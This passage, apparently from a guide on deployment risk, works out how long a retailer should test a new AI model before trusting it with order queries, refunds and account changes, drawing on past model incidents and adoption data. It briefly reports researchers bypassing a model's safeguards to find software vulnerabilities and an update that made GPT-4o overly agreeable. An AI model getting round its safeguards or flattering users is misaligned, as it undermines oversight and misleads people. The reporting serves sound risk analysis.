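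| Trouble | Age of the model or update when it began | Time until noticed | Time until repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 withdrawn, June 2026 | 3 days | Same day | 19 days |
| GPT-4o update too eager to please, April 2025 | 0 days | Within 3 days | 3 days |
| Corrupted output from Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | About 3 weeks | Within 5 days | Between 2 and 3 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers, August 2025 | About 2½ months | About 3 weeks | 30 days for the first fix, 44 for the last platform |
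| Two bugs affecting GPT-5.5 in the coding agent Codex, May 2026 | Under a month | About 2 days | About 3 days |
| Claude Code losing track of its earlier reasoning, March 2026 | Change to the harness | No date given | At most 25 days |

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for reasons unrelated to how well the model did its customers' work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released the model on 9 June and the US government applied export controls to it on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers could bypass its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. The order restricted access for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

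The controls lasted 18 days, and access returned the day after they ended. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also reports the return. Anthropic argues that the technique exposed nothing dangerous, because several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Either way, a retailer that had switched everything to Fable 5 on 10 June and dismantled its old set-up would have had no working agent two days later.

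According to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI released an update on 25 April that made GPT-4o overly agreeable, although expert testers had raised concerns. OpenAI rolled the update back three days later and published an explanation on 2 May.

Faults in the software that runs a model can be much harder to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped. On 5 August, the company's systems began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs, which gave worse answers. A routine change in how traffic was distributed on 29 August sent more requests to those servers, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. A misconfiguration on 25 August produced stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious errors in code. Another change around the same time triggered a hidden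 bug that could make models discard the most likely next token.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and small canary groups missed the faults, partly because the tests were noisy and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each fault also affected different models and platforms, so customers' complaints didn't point to a single cause. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quoted Anthropic's notice about Opus 4.1 on 30 August, two days after that fault ended. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the whole incident resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the routing fault began.

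A customer's own checks might not have done much better at first. If the retailer had sent 50 separate test requests a day when 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong servers, it would have had a one-in-three chance of reaching one of those servers on any given day, and the answer might still have looked normal.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 about its coding agent and related products to three changes in the harness, all resolved by 20 April. Customers who called the models directly were not affected. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, describes one change from 26 March that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

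Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that another of the changes, an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, made Opus 4.7 worse at coding. The article is weak evidence for this and for the GPT-5.5 row, which also relies on it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms.

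Published information about a model can also change soon after release. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that, by the evening after GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI had altered several of the benchmark results in its announcement. A company that chose its candidates from the launch-day figures should check those figures again.

The retailer can't use these cases to work out how likely a new model is to develop a fault in a given week. That likelihood is a hazard rate, the number of faults that begin in a period divided by the number of models that could have developed one. The cases cover only faults that somebody noticed and wrote about, so they leave out releases that went smoothly and faults that providers repaired without an announcement. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail.

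The record shows that serious trouble can surface within three days and that subtler faults can take weeks to find and repair. Waiting until a model has been out for a while gives only partial protection. Sonnet 4 had been out for months when its requests were misrouted, so the retailer could have had this problem with the model it was already using.

### The case for moving quickly

Many teams hardly wait at all. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Vercel, which runs a model gateway called AI Gateway, found that models have a half-life of six weeks. Vercel published the finding in November 2026.

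A half-life is the time a quantity takes to fall by half. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines* adds that a model's use peaks within a month of its release, and that three in four teams using it switch to another within the following month. If teams leave at a steady rate, half have left two weeks after the peak, or about six weeks after release. The half-life probably describes this six-week period, although Clubic doesn't define its starting point. More than half of requests to language models went to models less than two months old, compared with under three in ten before.

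Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* drew on more than 200,000 teams in its first edition, and high-volume workloads used over 30 models on average. These figures cover only the gateway's own customers. Clubic points out that easy switching is the gateway's main attraction, so its customers probably switch models more than most.

Price also explains some of the movement. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and that more of them moved to Opus 5, at about half the price per token, than to any other model. The half-life therefore measures how fast traffic moves, and it isn't evidence that six weeks or less is long enough to wait before trusting a model with payments.

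Still, delaying a switch to a better model means more failures. In the first invented comparison of the two models, the incumbent failed on 70 order queries a day and the candidate on 28, so a month's delay would mean 1,260 more failed queries. In tests by Casey and colleagues, Verint's main replacement beat the old model by about 6 to 10 points. If live questions resembled the test questions, each month of delay at 5.3 million chats would mean very roughly 340,000 to 520,000 fewer correct answers.

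The current model may also have a fault that the new one lacks, such as the missing identity check in the kettle refund. That fault would continue during a long wait unless the retailer fixed it in the harness first.

Falling prices are a weaker reason to hurry. Thoughtworks cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, and by 66% a quarter just after that level first appears. A company that never switches will soon be paying too much, but one that waits a quarter may get a lower price. If a task costs $0.15 on a new model in October, the same performance might cost about $0.05 in January.

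The current model's retirement date sets a firm limit on how long a team can wait before switching. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* reports that Anthropic guarantees 60 days' notice before a model stops accepting requests. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, about a year after its release. Casey and colleagues describe a replacement cycle of roughly 12 months, with little time to migrate every affected product.

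If bank disputes take up to 60 days to arrive, a retailer that starts testing on the day of the notice won't have complete results for a single refund before the current model is retired, so it needs to have tested a successor before the notice comes. Even a year is too short for some tests. A 5% canary handles 1,825 refunds in a year, enough to rule out a failure rate of 0.16% but not 0.1%.

### The case for waiting

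Ankit Jain of Wingify, whose stages resemble the retailer's, told Financial Express that an agent's new capability can take weeks to reach shadow use and "a quarter or two" before it gets limited autonomy. This is one executive's account, and he gave no failure rates, but his times are similar to the times calculated for the retailer's refunds.

Two quarters is more than four times Vercel's half-life figure, so a company that waits that long will often adopt a model that most gateway customers have already left. AI Central counts seven Opus models from May 2025 to July 2026, about one every ten weeks. A company that spent two quarters on each would use only every second or third model.

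For refunds, that seems reasonable. The retailer can finish testing one model while newer ones come out, and skip those it doesn't need. If it started again with every release, it might never complete a test. Waiting also means that some earlier adopters will find the obvious faults before the retailer's canary begins. TechCentral.ie reports that GPT-6 Astra accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI models through Vercel's gateway two days after Vercel added it.

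Setting a separate wait for each task resolves much of the disagreement. A month's delay on order queries means more than a thousand failed answers that the candidate would have got right. The same delay on refunds, where the candidate would save $0.50 each, costs the retailer $1,500, which is less than the cost of four wrong refunds at $400 each.

### Waits for the retailer's tasks

The table combines the three clocks. The exposure figures come from the arithmetic above and the volumes and delays invented for the retailer. The days for early faults are a judgement, because a rate can't be calculated from the record of past cases. They range from one week to the 44 days that the slowest repair took.

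| Work | Consequence and reversibility | Exposure | Business cycle | Early faults, counted from release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order queries | Low, and a second message can correct a mistake | 299 at 70 a day: 5 days | A full week: 7 days | 7 days | 1 week |
| Changes of delivery address | Moderate, and reversible until the parcel leaves | 299 at 50 a day, plus 10 days for complaints: 16 days | A full week: 7 days | 14 days | 16 days |
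| Refunds under $50, held for a day | Moderate, and staff can cancel the payment | 299 at 10 a day, plus the hold: 31 days | One month-end: up to 31 days | 30 days | 1 month |
| All refunds, paid at once | High, and hard to reverse | 2,396 at 50 a day, plus 60 days for disputes: 108 days | One month-end: up to 31 days, with January returns kept separate | 44 days | 108 days |
| Changes of email address | Severe, and possibly irreversible | No number is enough | Not applicable | Not applicable | Staff keep approving them |

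For order queries and delivery addresses, testing 299 tasks gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of such tasks. For refunds, 2,396 are enough only if no payment is wrong. One ordinary mistake would raise the number needed to about 3,800, which would take 76 days of drafts instead of 48.

Disputes account for more than half of the 108 days. If staff read every refund the candidate declined, the wait would fall to 48 days. The retailer can also save time by testing a model that came out six weeks earlier, because the early-fault clock starts at release and will have nearly run out.

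A shop with five refunds a day can't copy the last column. Even if it observed every refund, it would need 480 days to collect 2,396, and the provider might retire the model before then. It should keep a person in charge of the payments, or cap them low enough that it can accept a higher failure rate.

### What restarts the clock

All these counts belong to one configuration, and a change to it can make some of the evidence out of date.

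| Change | What the retailer has to repeat |
|---|---|
| New snapshot, or a new model behind the same name | All three clocks |
| New system prompt | Exposure on every type of task that uses the prompt |
| New or altered tool | Exposure on tasks that call the tool |
| New safeguard from the provider | A check for refusals and fallbacks, then exposure on the tasks affected |
| New kind of task | Exposure and the business cycle for that task |

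A model can change while its name stays the same. AI Central reports that Anthropic's fixed model identifiers refer to frozen snapshots, whereas the model behind OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna names can change. If the retailer uses a fixed identifier, it has to migrate when the provider retires the snapshot. If it uses a general name, the waiting period may restart without the retailer knowing. For refunds, it should use a snapshot wherever it can.

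Safeguards can change even when the model stays the same. Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects potentially harmful requests. In over 99% of cases, it blocks the technique that Amazon found, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, so a software company that tested Fable 5 in its first three days would now get some of its answers from a different model. It would need to count how often that happens and test Opus 4.8 on those tasks too.

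If every small edit restarted a 108-day wait, the retailer would never improve its prompt. It can collect minor edits and release them together once a month, after replaying the locked tasks. It can also keep evidence from work that a change doesn't affect. Suppose the retailer alters a tool that the agent uses in 10% of refunds. The traces show which refunds those are, and at ten a day, it takes 30 days to collect 299 new ones. The record for the other 90% remains valid as long as the new version doesn't make the agent call the tool more often.

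New kinds of task are easy to overlook because they can arrive without any change to the software. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. If customers start asking the retailer's agent to split a refund between two cards, the candidate is untested on that work, however many ordinary refunds it has paid correctly.
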